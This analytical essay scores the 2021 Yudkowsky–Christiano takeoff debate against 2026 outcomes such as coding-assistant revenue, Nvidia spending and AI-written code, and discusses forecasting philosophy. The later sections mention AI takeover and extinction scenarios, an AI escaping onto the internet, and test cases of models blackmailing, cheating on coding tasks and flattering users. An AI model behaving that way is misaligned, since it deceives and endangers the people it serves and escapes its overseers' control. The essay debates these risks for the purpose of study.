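| Yudkowsky, fairly firmly: models need a big architectural change to get past GPT-3's limits | Christiano thought larger models and perhaps a new training goal would do | Same basic network, new training method | Disputed |
| Yudkowsky, as a weak prediction: the time from weak to superhuman performance keeps shrinking | Christiano expected years, not decades | About three and a half years in Olympiad mathematics | Neither |
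| Yudkowsky: spending over $50 billion on one project looks a little like Christiano's world, and $10 trillion strongly so | Christiano expected about $10 trillion for the whole effort | Over $50 billion only if a whole data-centre programme counts as one project | Christiano, very slightly |
| Yudkowsky, very tentatively: AI kills everyone before self-driving cars are commercial | Christiano expected wide deployment first | Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in some cities | Christiano, if taxis count |
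| Yudkowsky, firmly: world output stays on trend until the end | Christiano expected a boom first, at no fixed date | Growth of about 3% a year | Neither |

### Coding assistants

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether Codex was useful. Christiano called it a far better demonstration than anything before it, but still useless in practice. He expected it to improve steadily, while Yudkowsky expected "various jumps in its capability over the years", along with imitators.

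Coding assistants are now a large business. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) describes a market that barely existed two years earlier. In 2021, Carl Shulman put the whole American software industry at close to half a trillion dollars and said regulators would hardly slow AI down there. The assistants also improved roughly as Christiano described. On METR's tests, the best models of March, August and November 2025 each roughly doubled the time horizon of the one before. But Yudkowsky could call three doublings in a year a series of jumps, so this is only slight evidence against him.

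Revenue is a different matter. If Codex had started at $10 million in 2021 and doubled every year, it would have reached $320 million by 2026. OpenAI withdrew the original model in 2023 and later reused the name, so nobody can check that forecast directly. The nearest comparison is Anthropic's Claude Code, and a Chinese article on the rivalry between the two products, DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), gives its annualized revenue:

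| Date in 2026 | Claude Code, annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| February | about $2.5 billion |
| End of March | over $6 billion |
| End of April | over $10 billion |
| June | over $14 billion |
| 6 July | $14.3 billion |
| 3 August | $14.5 billion |
| 10 August | $15.1 billion |

The weekly figures are a tracking firm's estimates, but the overall pattern is clear. Revenue rose more than fivefold in four months, which would have taken two and a half years at Christiano's rate, and then almost stopped growing. Christiano had said big jumps in value would surprise him more than failures would. Yudkowsky had said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated industry such as Codex. He deserves some credit for that, but less than if he had made the bet.

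Revenue has grown more smoothly for the industry as a whole. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled to $30 billion in 2025, and reached $105 billion by August 2026. Growing 3.5-fold in eight months is equivalent to growing more than sixfold in a year, so growth has been speeding up from an already large base.

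Yudkowsky had warned that people who like smooth curves can always find a measure that gives one, but there is a reason to prefer the total here. Christiano's theory of takeoff is about whole classes of technology attracting money as they become useful. When customers switch from one company's assistant to another's, a product's revenue jumps without any change in how much AI the economy uses. Christiano's guess about Codex, however, was about a product, and it was a poor forecast of how such a product would grow.

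### AI in AI research

Christiano said AI would automate AI research gradually, before the end of the world, and he was more definite about this than about almost anything else. His milestone was the point at which AI made the entire field progress twice as fast. Yudkowsky asked whether the milestone would count if journal editors still worked at their old speed. Christiano answered that he meant overall output, including any practical bottlenecks, and that he would have been wrong if people remained the bottleneck forever.

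Yudkowsky said that AI doing all the research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, and therefore doesn't happen. He didn't want to sound definite before he understood what the phrase meant, but said he would not be surprised if someone built a strange, powerful prototype without using AI for large parts of the research, either because earlier versions were no good at it or because big companies had not adopted them.

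According to DoNews, Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Its securities filing in October put the figure at over 90% for September. Writing code is only part of research, but METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly because of AI, which suggests that other parts of research have sped up too. This puts Anthropic, though not the entire field, close to Christiano's milestone.

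This is Christiano's best result in the register, because the claim was central to his view and Yudkowsky had hesitated to accept the outcome. It also leads to a test for the middle of 2027. If Anthropic follows the pattern in his crossover argument and the next doubling takes six months, METR should find the company moving at about four times its old pace by then.

Another of Christiano's remarks points the opposite way. On 21 September he listed things he thought could not happen before world output had doubled in four years, including a giant project in which Google automated Google without much effect on the outside economy. Anthropic is automating a good deal of its own work while world output grows at its usual rate. It also sells the same AI to other companies for tens of billions of dollars a year, so the outside effect is not small by ordinary standards, but Christiano never said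 how large an effect he meant.

### Investment

In 2021, Christiano expected AI to grow to "absurd levels quite fast". He thought low growth would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky's model was also consistent with AI staying small. High growth is therefore evidence for Christiano, although weaker evidence if Yudkowsky's model also allowed it.

Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110% in a year and 37 times the figure of about $2.9 billion for the same quarter of 2021. On average, revenue doubled slightly more than once a year over those five years. At the latest rate, customers are spending $430 billion a year on Nvidia's data-centre products. Nvidia also expects to need many more parts. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27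 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

Yudkowsky had found enormous growth in the use of AI chips plausible when Shulman predicted it. But he called a world in which companies invested trillions in AI and already earned trillions in revenue "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Spending has not reached that level, so the growth so far favours Christiano only slightly. Christiano had also said that a leap in spending from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. Doubling annually is much more gradual.

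Yudkowsky's thresholds were for spending on a single project, so the result depends on what counts as a project. Training one model costs far less than $50 billion. A company's data centre programme can cost more, and in January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion over four years. Yudkowsky's phrase "particular AGI megaprojects" (AGI is AI with general abilities like a person's) could cover such a programme, although the data centres also serve paying customers. Even if it does, he had said only that an observer should start to think, weakly, that the world looked a little like Christiano's.

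The $10 trillion level is a long way off. If Nvidia's data-centre sales kept doubling every year, they would add up to $10 trillion in about four years. Christiano's figure also included chip factories, research and buildings. This comparison could therefore become informative around 2030 if the trend continues.

### Nvidia's markup

Christiano thought Nvidia sold its graphics chips at about ten times what they cost to make, and that competitors would erode this markup. He offered to compare its shares with those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips. He had already tried a similar idea, replacing his Nvidia shares with those of other chip companies. Over the previous year, these had gained 50% while Nvidia gained 70%, and he said this only made him like the bet more.

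A company's gross margin is the share of its revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, so a margin of m means that it sells at 1/(1 − m) times cost:

| Quarter | Gross margin | Price as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2021 | about 65% | 2.9 |
| August to October 2026 | 74.8% | 4.0 |
| November 2026 to January 2027, as forecast by the company | 71–72% | 3.4–3.6 |

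The 2026 margin comes from Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), and the forecast comes from secwatch.observer. These figures cover everything Nvidia sells, so they don't show whether Christiano's figure of ten times was right for particular chips. Nvidia's overall markup rose while its sales grew enormously. Even after the expected fall, the markup will be higher than when he predicted its decline.

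Christiano did no better on share prices. Nvidia's rose roughly eightfold between the debate and the end of 2025, while TSMC's rose about two and a half times. Over the first twelve months, however, both fell by around 40%, so a one-year bet would have been close to a tie. Yudkowsky had asked Christiano over what period he expected the markup to fall, but Christiano never specified one.

The outcome doesn't directly support Yudkowsky, because he said he had no forecast of his own. But he had remarked that a lasting markup of that size seemed odd under Christiano's view, in which heavy investment should compete such advantages away. Nvidia kept its lead even though hundreds of billions of dollars were at stake and Google was making rival chips, which is some evidence that one company can stay ahead in a lucrative and competitive field. Christiano's argument about takeoff depends more on the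 developers of AI models, among whom the leader's advantage has been short. The AI Futures Project estimated it at two months or less in late 2025.

### Did going beyond GPT-3 take a new architecture?

Both men thought GPT-3 often failed to grasp what was going on and expected this fault to disappear before the end. Christiano thought larger models would be enough, perhaps with a change in the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Yudkowsky expected a big architectural innovation in addition to larger models. He said GPT-6 or something like it would contain at least one change that he could have identified beforehand as larger than a tweak to normalization, a routine step that keeps a network's internal values in a workable range.

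The first test was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Yudkowsky had taken Christiano's view to imply that, since GPT-3 had cost about $12 million to train, somebody should be willing to spend $120 million on a successor by May 2022. With better algorithms, this would amount to 30 or 40 times as much effective effort. GPT-4 came out ten months after that date, and OpenAI's chief executive said it had cost more than $100 million. Yudkowsky had thought it might score well on benchmarks but seem hardly cleverer in conversation. Most users found it much cleverer, as Shulman had predicted. Yudkowsky had also said that if GPT-4 failed to scale impressively, the theory behind it would lose more credit than it had gained from GPT-3. GPT-4 did scale impressively, so the theory should gain a little credit.

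Reasoning models are much harder to classify. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. They write out many intermediate steps before answering, and developers train them by rewarding attempts that reach a correct answer, but they are still transformers, like GPT-3.

In 2021 Yudkowsky had agreed to say whether he would count various changes as large, and Christiano named five:

| Possible change | Yudkowsky's ruling in 2021 |
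|---|---|
| Looking up relevant text in a much longer input | Borderline; minor if the input is 3 times as long, but important at 100 times |
| Layers that solve optimization problems internally | Large |
| Reusing the network's internal results from one stretch of text in the next, with the same weights in every layer | Not large compared with an existing design that already did part of this |
| Random internal actions trained by reinforcement learning | Sounds large, though he wasn't sure he had understood it |
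| Many specialized sub-networks, only some of which run at a time | Tempted to call it small |

The fourth is the closest to a reasoning model, which also makes random choices on the way to an answer and learns from reinforcement which ones worked. Yudkowsky was right by that ruling. The match isn't exact, since a reasoning model's choices are words it writes down, not actions hidden inside the network. Christiano had also made an exception for changes to the loss, and rewarding correct answers instead of accurate prediction of the next word is such a change, since it leaves the architecture alone.

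The list shows why the question was a poor one. Christiano noticed that by these standards the field was already making more than one large change a year, and Yudkowsky replied that it is easy to find a big change but hard to find one that works. He also said that some odd trick might work much better than he expected and be what made GPT-5 different. With that allowance, almost any successful model would fit his statement.

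Christiano then proposed a better question: whether new ideas merely keep progress on its trend, save a factor of 10 or 100 in computing, or make models improve radically faster. The results on mathematics lean towards Yudkowsky's view. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a difficult American school contest, compared with 12% for its earlier model, GPT-4o. Shulman had said that a huge kink in results on mathematics or programming would be a sign of Yudkowsky's world if it came from one discovery and not from larger inputs. But o1 combined a discovery with larger inputs, since it also spent far more computing on each answer.

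Over a wider range of tasks, the effect looks more gradual. METR's latest time horizon for public models is about 13 months ahead of the trend of doubling every seven months. That lead built up over 20 months, which is an acceleration, but no single model produced it. Christiano was closer to right about the size of the steps, and Yudkowsky can fairly say that models did need a new way of learning. Neither had said in advance which of these points should settle their disagreement.

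### Outcomes that both men expected

Yudkowsky's clearest general forecast was that AI would go from barely managing a narrow task to beating everyone at it in less and less time. In chess, nine years passed between a computer's tournament win over the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988 and Deep Blue's defeat of the world champion in 1997. In Go, computers took about four years to get from strong amateur level to beating Lee Sedol. In Olympiad mathematics, AI took about three and a half years to get from solving its first two problems to winning a gold medal, and perfect scores followed a year later. The pattern is only rough, because the starting levels aren't equivalent and the times for Go and mathematics differ little.

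The pattern doesn't favour Yudkowsky, because Christiano agreed that such transitions would take years rather than decades, as they once had. They disagreed about how long AI would take to get from the level of a $50,000 programmer to that of a $500,000 one. Yudkowsky said it would take very little time by the time AI was replacing most of the cheaper programmers. Companies still employ those programmers, so the period his prediction covers has not begun.

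Some of Cotra's suggested signs also turned out uninformative. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million, but Yudkowsky had already said he wouldn't count huge pay for the luckiest few. Cotra's question about a model with 10 trillion parameters has become hard to answer because the leading companies no longer publish the sizes of their models.

Christiano also asked whether Yudkowsky would be surprised if AI were a big deal in ten years but nobody had built a world-changing general AI. Yudkowsky said he would be mildly surprised, but he could imagine a world with self-driving cars, a "super Codex" and a $100 billion industry in artificial companions. The success of coding assistants by 2026 is therefore at most weak evidence against his view.

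### Self-driving cars

Yudkowsky used self-driving cars to illustrate how regulation could hide AI's capabilities. He said the company that ended the world would have the technology to build a true self-driving car, but regulators would still have been a few years from approving it when everyone died. Christiano thought such cars would very likely be in wide use by then. A commenter under the log quoted a more direct statement in which Yudkowsky very tentatively guessed that AI would kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercially available.

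Driverless taxis now sell rides in several American and Chinese cities. If "commercial" means that customers can pay for a ride with nobody at the wheel, the guess was wrong. The commenter had suggested a stricter test, a publicly available car that could drive itself from an East Coast city to a West Coast one. No service offers that yet. Yudkowsky also replied that he could infer very little from his model about how much time would remain after people could buy such a car. The taxis support Christiano's expectation that regulators would allow useful AI, but they are not yet "everywhere", as he had predicted they would be before the end.

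### World output and the two takeoff criteria

World output has kept growing at about 3% a year. At that rate it rises by 13% in four years, whereas a slow takeoff requires a rise of 100%. Yudkowsky predicted ordinary growth until the end, and Christiano predicted it until AI became far more productive than it is now, so growth so far is consistent with both predictions.

Yudkowsky guessed more specifically that having ten times as many programmers would not raise world output much, though he thought he could easily be wrong. The coding boom fits that guess, but its effect on world output would be hard to see yet, because $105 billion is less than a thousandth of the total.

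Neither criterion has been met or refuted. Christiano's requires output to complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling, and neither has occurred. If the four years began in January 2026 and output grew by 3% in the first year, it would have to grow by about 25% in each of the next three to double. If they begin in January 2027, the doubling can't be complete until the end of 2030. Yudkowsky's prediction fails only if such a four-year doubling happens while the world is intact, so it can't have failed yet.

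Christiano did name one event that would prove him wrong early, a superintelligence remaking the solar system by 2025. That did not happen, but Yudkowsky had not predicted it for that date. Christiano distinguished it from a stage when things merely feel crazy, with Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chip manufacturing expanding massively and the prices of its inputs soaring. Parts of that description now fit. Yudkowsky had asked what would follow if this stage came and the world ended less than four years later, before output had doubled. Christiano's forecast would then fail even though the signs he listed had appeared, so the present boom is consistent with his view but can't confirm it.

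Shulman held a position between the two that also fits the evidence. He expected AI at a broadly human level to lead to an intelligence explosion in less than a year, but thought that systems that were weaker in some ways and had advantages in others would produce a great deal of economic value first. On this view, a boom in AI revenue is to be expected and does not guarantee a four-year doubling.

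The revenue figures suggest that the views' predictions will have to diverge by about early 2030. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled every year from its August level, it would equal a tenth of world output by then. Revenue overstates what a company adds to output, because some of it pays for chips and electricity, but growth on that scale would still be obvious in world output statistics. Before then, either revenue growth will slow, world output will start to accelerate as Christiano expects, or the abrupt end that Yudkowsky expects will come.

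## How to judge a refusal to make near-term predictions

Several of the comparisons between 2021 and 2026 favour neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano, because Yudkowsky had made no forecast to compare with Christiano's. Yudkowsky thinks it was reasonable not to make one, since his theory is about how AI development ends. Christiano objected less to the lack of forecasts than to Yudkowsky claiming success without them.

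### Why silence can be reasonable

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Rubber rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to hold back the hot gas. They couldn't say how likely a failure was, and shuttles had flown 24 times without a disaster. Their managers overruled them. *Challenger* launched in near-freezing air, a seal failed, and all seven people aboard died.

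The 24 earlier flights were poor evidence against the warning, because the seals had never been colder than about 12°C at launch. People who believed the engineers and people who thought them alarmist would both have expected those flights to return safely. A theory about new conditions can be true even if it predicts nothing different about the old ones, and a danger can be real even if nobody can test it safely beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares defend *If Anyone Builds It* similarly when they decline to predict dates.

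Forecasting also takes effort. In a conversation with Christiano and Cotra on 21 September 2021, Yudkowsky said that learning to beat superforecasters in particular fields might win him prestige but was not the right way to use his energy. Christiano said that seemed fair. After the Olympiad bet, Christiano wrote that it might hurt both his and Yudkowsky's reputations. A quick forecast usually overlooks something, and it is easier to taunt someone about a mistake than to boast about a win.

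Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone can see far enough ahead. He once asked a group of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that definitely could not be done within two years. After a silence, one of them named Winograd schemas, a test in which a machine has to work out what a pronoun refers to. The prediction was only narrowly correct, because machines passed the test the year after the two years ended. Yudkowsky concluded that, except in very obvious cases, people can reliably say "not yet" only about two years ahead. A sceptic who keeps saying that something is more than five years away will be right for a long time, but will still be saying it two years before it happens. Christiano answered that how far ahead he could predict depended on how long and steady the trend was. The Olympiad result fits Yudkowsky's account, since Christiano at first gave AI less than a 4%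 chance of winning a gold medal, and it won one less than four years later.

People who extend trends don't predict everything either. In the comments under the log of 14 September, one reader posted a graph of scores on Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well a model predicts text. GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend, so the reader didn't find it very surprising. Gwern Branwen replied with an imaginary interview in which a forecaster can say how far scores will fall, but not at what score a model will learn new tasks from a few examples, or hack computers and escape onto the internet. Branwen asked who had said in 2018 that a model of GPT-3's size would learn from a few examples, and the reader could not name anyone.

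Yudkowsky said this was part of the reason he had trouble betting with Christiano. Christiano replied that he was happy to forecast revenue, jobs or any benchmark people cared about, and that anyone who thought these were the wrong measures should propose others. His offer answers part of the objection, because revenue is much closer to what people care about than a text-prediction score, but it doesn't address the particular abilities that made GPT-3 surprising.

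Yudkowsky was still willing to discuss the near term. On 21 September he suggested that he and Christiano talk about where AI was going over the next three years and have someone review the log afterwards. If one of them agreed with the other's prediction, its success would not count for either. Cotra preferred a spreadsheet because chat logs are tiring to read, but Yudkowsky thought making one would be so much work that it would never happen.

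### What Christiano asked for in return

In a debate with Yudkowsky on 14 September, Christiano accepted that their real disagreement might not lead to any observable difference before the end. In that case, he said, Yudkowsky should not claim that his worldview had made great predictions or that the rival view had made bad ones. A week later, Christiano added that if their methods agreed about everything until then, there was "no track record distinction between them". By the same rule, he too would have to stop saying that his way of forecasting had done better.

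Christiano doubted that the condition held, however. He found it strange that one deep truth about AI would take people like him by surprise when there were no other facts like it about the world. He asked whether Yudkowsky knew of any other case in which a surface trend had hidden a predictable deep change. Yudkowsky answered that things sometimes break above trend unpredictably, but Christiano had asked about predictable changes. Christiano granted that it would make sense for the one example to come from the field Yudkowsky had thought about most.

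Christiano also wanted bets to guard against his own hindsight. He wrote that he constantly saw things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky's view, such as machine-learning papers with surprisingly large effects, although he saw more evidence against it. But he couldn't be sure what that view would have predicted in each case, and with a bet he wouldn't have to guess.

An example came up that same week, when markets fell over the troubles of Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property company. Yudkowsky, who had read about Evergrande several weeks earlier, argued that if even financial markets react so late, we can't rely on wise investment to make AI's economic effects early and smooth. Christiano looked up the numbers and found that the market had drifted down 2.5% over two weeks and dropped another 1.5% between Friday and Tuesday. Yudkowsky replied that 2% was more or less noise and that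 he had meant the wider swings close to Evergrande. Neither had said beforehand how big a fall would count, so each could keep his own interpretation.

Yudkowsky's main reply was to suggest that Christiano publish a five-year forecast without waiting for an opponent. He said he could do the same in macroeconomics, where he thought he knew more than most people around him, by writing down claims that contradicted popular opinion. He named two people who had earned a reputation this way in AI. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had said he could conquer Go and then did, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had predicted that larger language models would keep improving. Yudkowsky also wrote that it wasn't enough for Christiano to say afterwards that GPT-3 had been unsurprising, because a forecaster should say so in advance, preferably in public.

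Christiano listed some forecasts in response. He expected that over the next ten years developers would train powerful models mostly to imitate people over short stretches, then adjust them using much smaller amounts of feedback on longer tasks. Companies trained the chatbots of the next few years in roughly this way. He contrasted this with theorem proving working well, and the Olympiad results count against that part of his forecast.

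Christiano found the exercise unsatisfying because he knew how to compare two forecasters but not how to score one alone. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time has done badly if everyone else was right 95% of the time. Christiano could earn credit relative to markets or general opinion by publishing his forecasts, but readers still couldn't tell whether to trust him more than Yudkowsky, which was what the two were arguing about.

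### What "it might hold or break" costs

Yudkowsky described his near-term view in two ways, and one puts him at a much greater disadvantage in forecasting than the other. In the first, the world carries on as usual until it starts to end. Someone who believes this can extend the same trends as Christiano, assign the same probabilities, and forecast just as well while the trends hold.

The second appeared in the comments, where he wrote that Christiano thinks trends stay on course, while he himself would shrug and say that "they might stay on course or break". Suppose this means a 50% chance that a given trend holds each year, while a rival gives 95%. After five smooth years the likelihood ratio is

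(0.95 / 0.50)⁵ = 1.9⁵ = 25

or about 25 to 1 for the rival. The table shows what happens to more moderate sceptics, and what happens if the trend sometimes breaks.

| Sceptic's chance of a smooth year | Five smooth years | Four smooth, one break | Three smooth, two breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 to 1 for the rival | 1.3 to 1 for the rival | 15 to 1 for the sceptic |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 for the rival | 2 to 1 for the sceptic | 9.6 to 1 for the sceptic |
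| 90% | 1.3 to 1 for the rival | 1.6 to 1 for the sceptic | 3.4 to 1 for the sceptic |
| 95% | even | even | even |

Someone who declines to predict and gives a trend break a 50% chance every year is expecting one every other year, which is a stronger claim than it sounds. Ignorance doesn't justify any particular number. Someone who divides the possibilities into steady, faster and slower could just as well give each a third, and after five steady years would be behind a forecaster who gave the trend 95% each year by 188 to 1. A person who doesn't know how often trends break does better to use the historical rate or copy someone who has studied it. A sceptic who gives the trend 80% each year falls only a little behind the 95% forecaster over five steady years and moves ahead after one break, while a sceptic at 50% is still behind.

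Yudkowsky never gave a figure for such trends, so nobody can say how much he has lost. Christiano complained that the conversation kept moving between the two positions. When he said that Yudkowsky's picture of advanced AI didn't resemble today's world, Yudkowsky would answer that the world is always discontinuous in that way and cite AlphaGo or the transformer. When Christiano then offered to bet on anything, the disagreement seemed to disappear. Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky had agreed with him about everything in the near term, he might have suspected Yudkowsky of using one view for the present and a stranger one for the future. He decided instead that Yudkowsky was being honest when he said he didn't understand how a gradualist makes predictions.

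A forecaster, honest or not, has to choose whether to predict something other than business as usual. One who predicts business as usual loses no credibility in quiet years, but gains none from surprises such as AlphaGo, having expected them no more than the rival did.

### What the philosophy of science can settle

Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must rule out something people could observe. He admired Einstein's prediction that the Sun's gravity bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure, because astronomers could have measured a different angle during the 1919 eclipse.

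Yudkowsky's view of takeoff is easier to falsify than Christiano's. It rules out a four-year doubling of world output before the end of the world, so people would be alive to observe a doubling that refuted it. An abrupt takeoff would refute Christiano's view, but if Yudkowsky is right about what follows, nobody would survive to observe the refutation. So falsifiability alone can't be what separates them. Popper also wanted predictions to be risky, meaning that they would probably fail if the theory were false. Ordinary growth for the next few years isn't a risky prediction, because almost everyone expects it.

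Yudkowsky has set much the same standard himself. In "Making Beliefs Pay Rent", an essay from 2007, he argued that a belief should lead its holder to expect particular experiences and, better still, to rule some out. One of his examples is a ball falling from a building. If the building is 120 metres tall and gravity is 9.8 metres per second squared, the ball lands after

√(2 × 120 / 9.8) = 4.9 seconds

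To calculate when a dropped ball will land, you need to know its height as well as the strength of gravity. Yudkowsky's model of intelligence can fairly be defended in the same way. It may be true and still yield no dates, because he lacks a second quantity that would connect it to the calendar. This defence works only if he doesn't also claim that the timing of events has confirmed his model.

The psychologist Paul Meehl explained in 1978 why many successful predictions prove very little. If his theory of climate predicts that it will rain some time next April and it does, he wrote, nobody will be impressed. If it predicts rain on exactly seven days and it rains on seven, people may start to listen. Yudkowsky's prediction that Codex would make various jumps over the years was like the prediction of rain some time in April. Christiano's expectation that coding assistants would gradually improve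 was not much riskier. His guess that revenue would double annually was riskier, and it turned out to be wrong.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who had worked with Popper, was more forgiving of failed predictions. He pointed out that scientists rarely abandon a theory over one bad result, and that they are often right not to. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be. They also proposed an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but that planet didn't exist. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its repairs lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away what has already happened.

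Both men had added explanations to their theories to account for results that didn't fit. Christiano explained surprises such as EfficientZero by saying that few people had worked on the problem. This implies a new prediction, that jumps should be rare in crowded fields, though he didn't define "crowded". Yudkowsky explained the success of making models larger by saying that his arguments about self-improvement were still true and something else had happened first. This may well be correct, but it rules out nothing new. He did risk being wrong when he also predicted that models would need a big architectural change to get past GPT-3, and five years later people still dispute whether he was right.

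Lakatos set no deadline for giving up a struggling research programme, because it may recover. He asked only that both sides keep a public record of their successes and failures in the meantime, which is close to what Christiano wanted.

Philosophers also disagree about whether predicting a fact supports a theory more than explaining it afterwards. In an example Patrick Maher gave in 1988, one person records 99 coin tosses and then predicts the hundredth, while another correctly predicts all 99 before they happen. Both have the same list of results, but we would trust the second person more about the next toss. The first person could have recorded any sequence, but someone who predicts 99 tosses correctly probably has a good method.

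Explaining known facts is weak support for a theory that could have been adjusted to fit different facts. If the theory could not have been adjusted, it matters much less whether the theory or the facts came first. This bears on Ngo's request for advance predictions, because Yudkowsky's best evidence is human evolution, which he knew about before he built his theory. His account of why elephants and dinosaurs never became intelligent has several adjustable parts, including how much each animal would have gained from being smarter. The account is some evidence for his theory, but weaker evidence than if he had derived it before the facts were known.

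### The dispute over track records

A similar argument arose in 2022 over forecasts on Metaculus. Forecasters there had brought forward their date for a weak form of general AI by about five years. On 18 April, Yudkowsky responded on Twitter that a slightly better reasoner spends a lifetime "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". He wondered whether the forecasters could predict what their own forecast would be in three years. On 12 May, DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could play games and hold a conversation, and forecasters brought the date forward by about another five years.

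The forecaster Jotto999 responded with *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. The post compares Yudkowsky to market pundits who always warn of trouble and claim credit after every fall in prices. Jotto999 argues that a track record counts only if the forecaster registers predictions in advance, words them clearly enough for people to agree on what happened, attaches probabilities, and makes enough of them to rule out luck and selection. Yudkowsky had done none of this on the site he was mocking. Jotto999 first wrote that Yudkowsky had claimed to have a great track record, but changed "claimed" to "implied" when a commenter objected that Yudkowsky had never said so.

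Yudkowsky answered that his April remark implied a further shift within three years, and counted it as a successful advance prediction. Another commenter pointed out that most Metaculus forecasters would have predicted that too, and gave an 80% chance of another five-year shift in the following three years. Even if Yudkowsky had been 95% sure in April and the others 80%, the likelihood ratio in his favor would be only 1.2 to 1.

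Yudkowsky's criticism rested on a sound idea. Forecasters who know which way they will revise next month should do so now, so their revisions should look random. But two moves in the same direction are too few to show that a crowd is making this mistake. One forecaster also gave a different reason for moving from 2034 to 2026. The question required a single system to do several unrelated things, and until Gato it wasn't clear that anybody would bother to build one. So the revision was partly about the question's wording, not how fast AI was improving.

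Rob Bensinger, who had edited the 2021 conversations, defended Yudkowsky on other grounds. He thought people were using "track record" in both a strict sense and an ordinary one. In the ordinary sense, anyone who has said things in public has a track record, and others can roughly judge how those statements turned out. Bensinger objected that Jotto999 was judging Yudkowsky by the strict sense, though almost nobody in the field has a track record of that kind, while repeating other people's criticisms that relied on the ordinary sense. He also thought it was hard to turn an unstable, wordless feeling about what is likely into numbers without distorting it. He didn't expect the numbers to reveal much, because neither he nor Yudkowsky claimed any special ability to predict narrow advances in AI.

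Jotto999 granted that informal successes may suggest talent, but said they are far easier to select and reinterpret than scored forecasts. For example, Yudkowsky says he first bought an American stock index fund in 2020, on the day the market reached its lowest point that year. This was one trade, and people are more likely to mention such a trade if it went well.

The 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson shows the limits of the informal method. Yudkowsky says he came off better, and commenters found evidence for this. Hanson had expected AI that could use CYC, a hand-built database of common sense, to arrive well before AI that could learn from ordinary human writing, and language models proved him wrong. But the debate was also about whether a small team could build an AI that took over the world. One commenter thought this looked even less likely in 2022, because AI projects were spending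 billions of dollars. Another replied that small teams had still produced some of the most important advances. Who won depends on which question one considers more important. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* aims to draw attention to failures that newer readers might not know about. It describes an initial impression that a dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career.

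Bensinger was right that unscored statements are evidence, and people who rely on them have to include the ones that turned out wrong. Such statements can give a reader reason to take someone seriously, but showing that this person forecasts better than Metaculus would require both to answer the same questions.

### The charge that the theory can't be refuted

The most direct version of this criticism is in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, where Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes predictions only about future superintelligent machines. They think a theory about how training shapes AI should also predict something testable about weaker systems, though they don't ask for evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work with AI, and published the essay on its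 website. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the kind of progress Mechanize's business depends on, which is a reason to check the essay's argument carefully but doesn't refute it.

Barnett and colleagues mainly dispute the claim that AI trained by current methods will have preferences alien to ours. The book's online supplement lists six kinds of behaviour as evidence for this claim, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks, antisemitic outbursts, and flattery. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of these are distinctly human. They seem right that the list can't distinguish alien motives from human ones. But the list does count against the view that making AI nice is easy, which is the view the book contrasted it with.

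The essay is less convincing about friendly behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because companies trained it to sound friendly. The essay compares this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies wants to poison the office. But people trust the colleague because they know from experience that very few colleagues are poisoners, and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent machines. If an AI would almost certainly sound friendly whether or not its motives were good, then even millions of friendly conversations are very weak evidence that they are.

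The essay also calls the theory unfalsifiable, yet it says that people rarely if ever catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which the theory would most naturally predict they would. These complaints are in tension, because if the observation counts against the theory, then the theory is testable. The essay's stronger complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models, or that models this capable would be so easy to make friendly, and then said that their theory had been compatible with both all along. Lakatos would have recognized this as a sign of degeneration. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer the complaint by naming, before the next generation of models appears, some behaviour that they expect and their critics don't.

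Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers get only one try, because methods tested on a weak AI must work the first time on one strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues reply that most technologies become safer through repeated use and repair, and that there is a wide range between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. One reader objected that learning to control weak models doesn't remove the one critical try, because some system will still be the first that could take over, however many harmless ones came before it. That is true, but the try is much less frightening if the previous system was almost as strong and people had years to study it. Whether they will have those years depends on takeoff speed, which Christiano and Yudkowsky debated.

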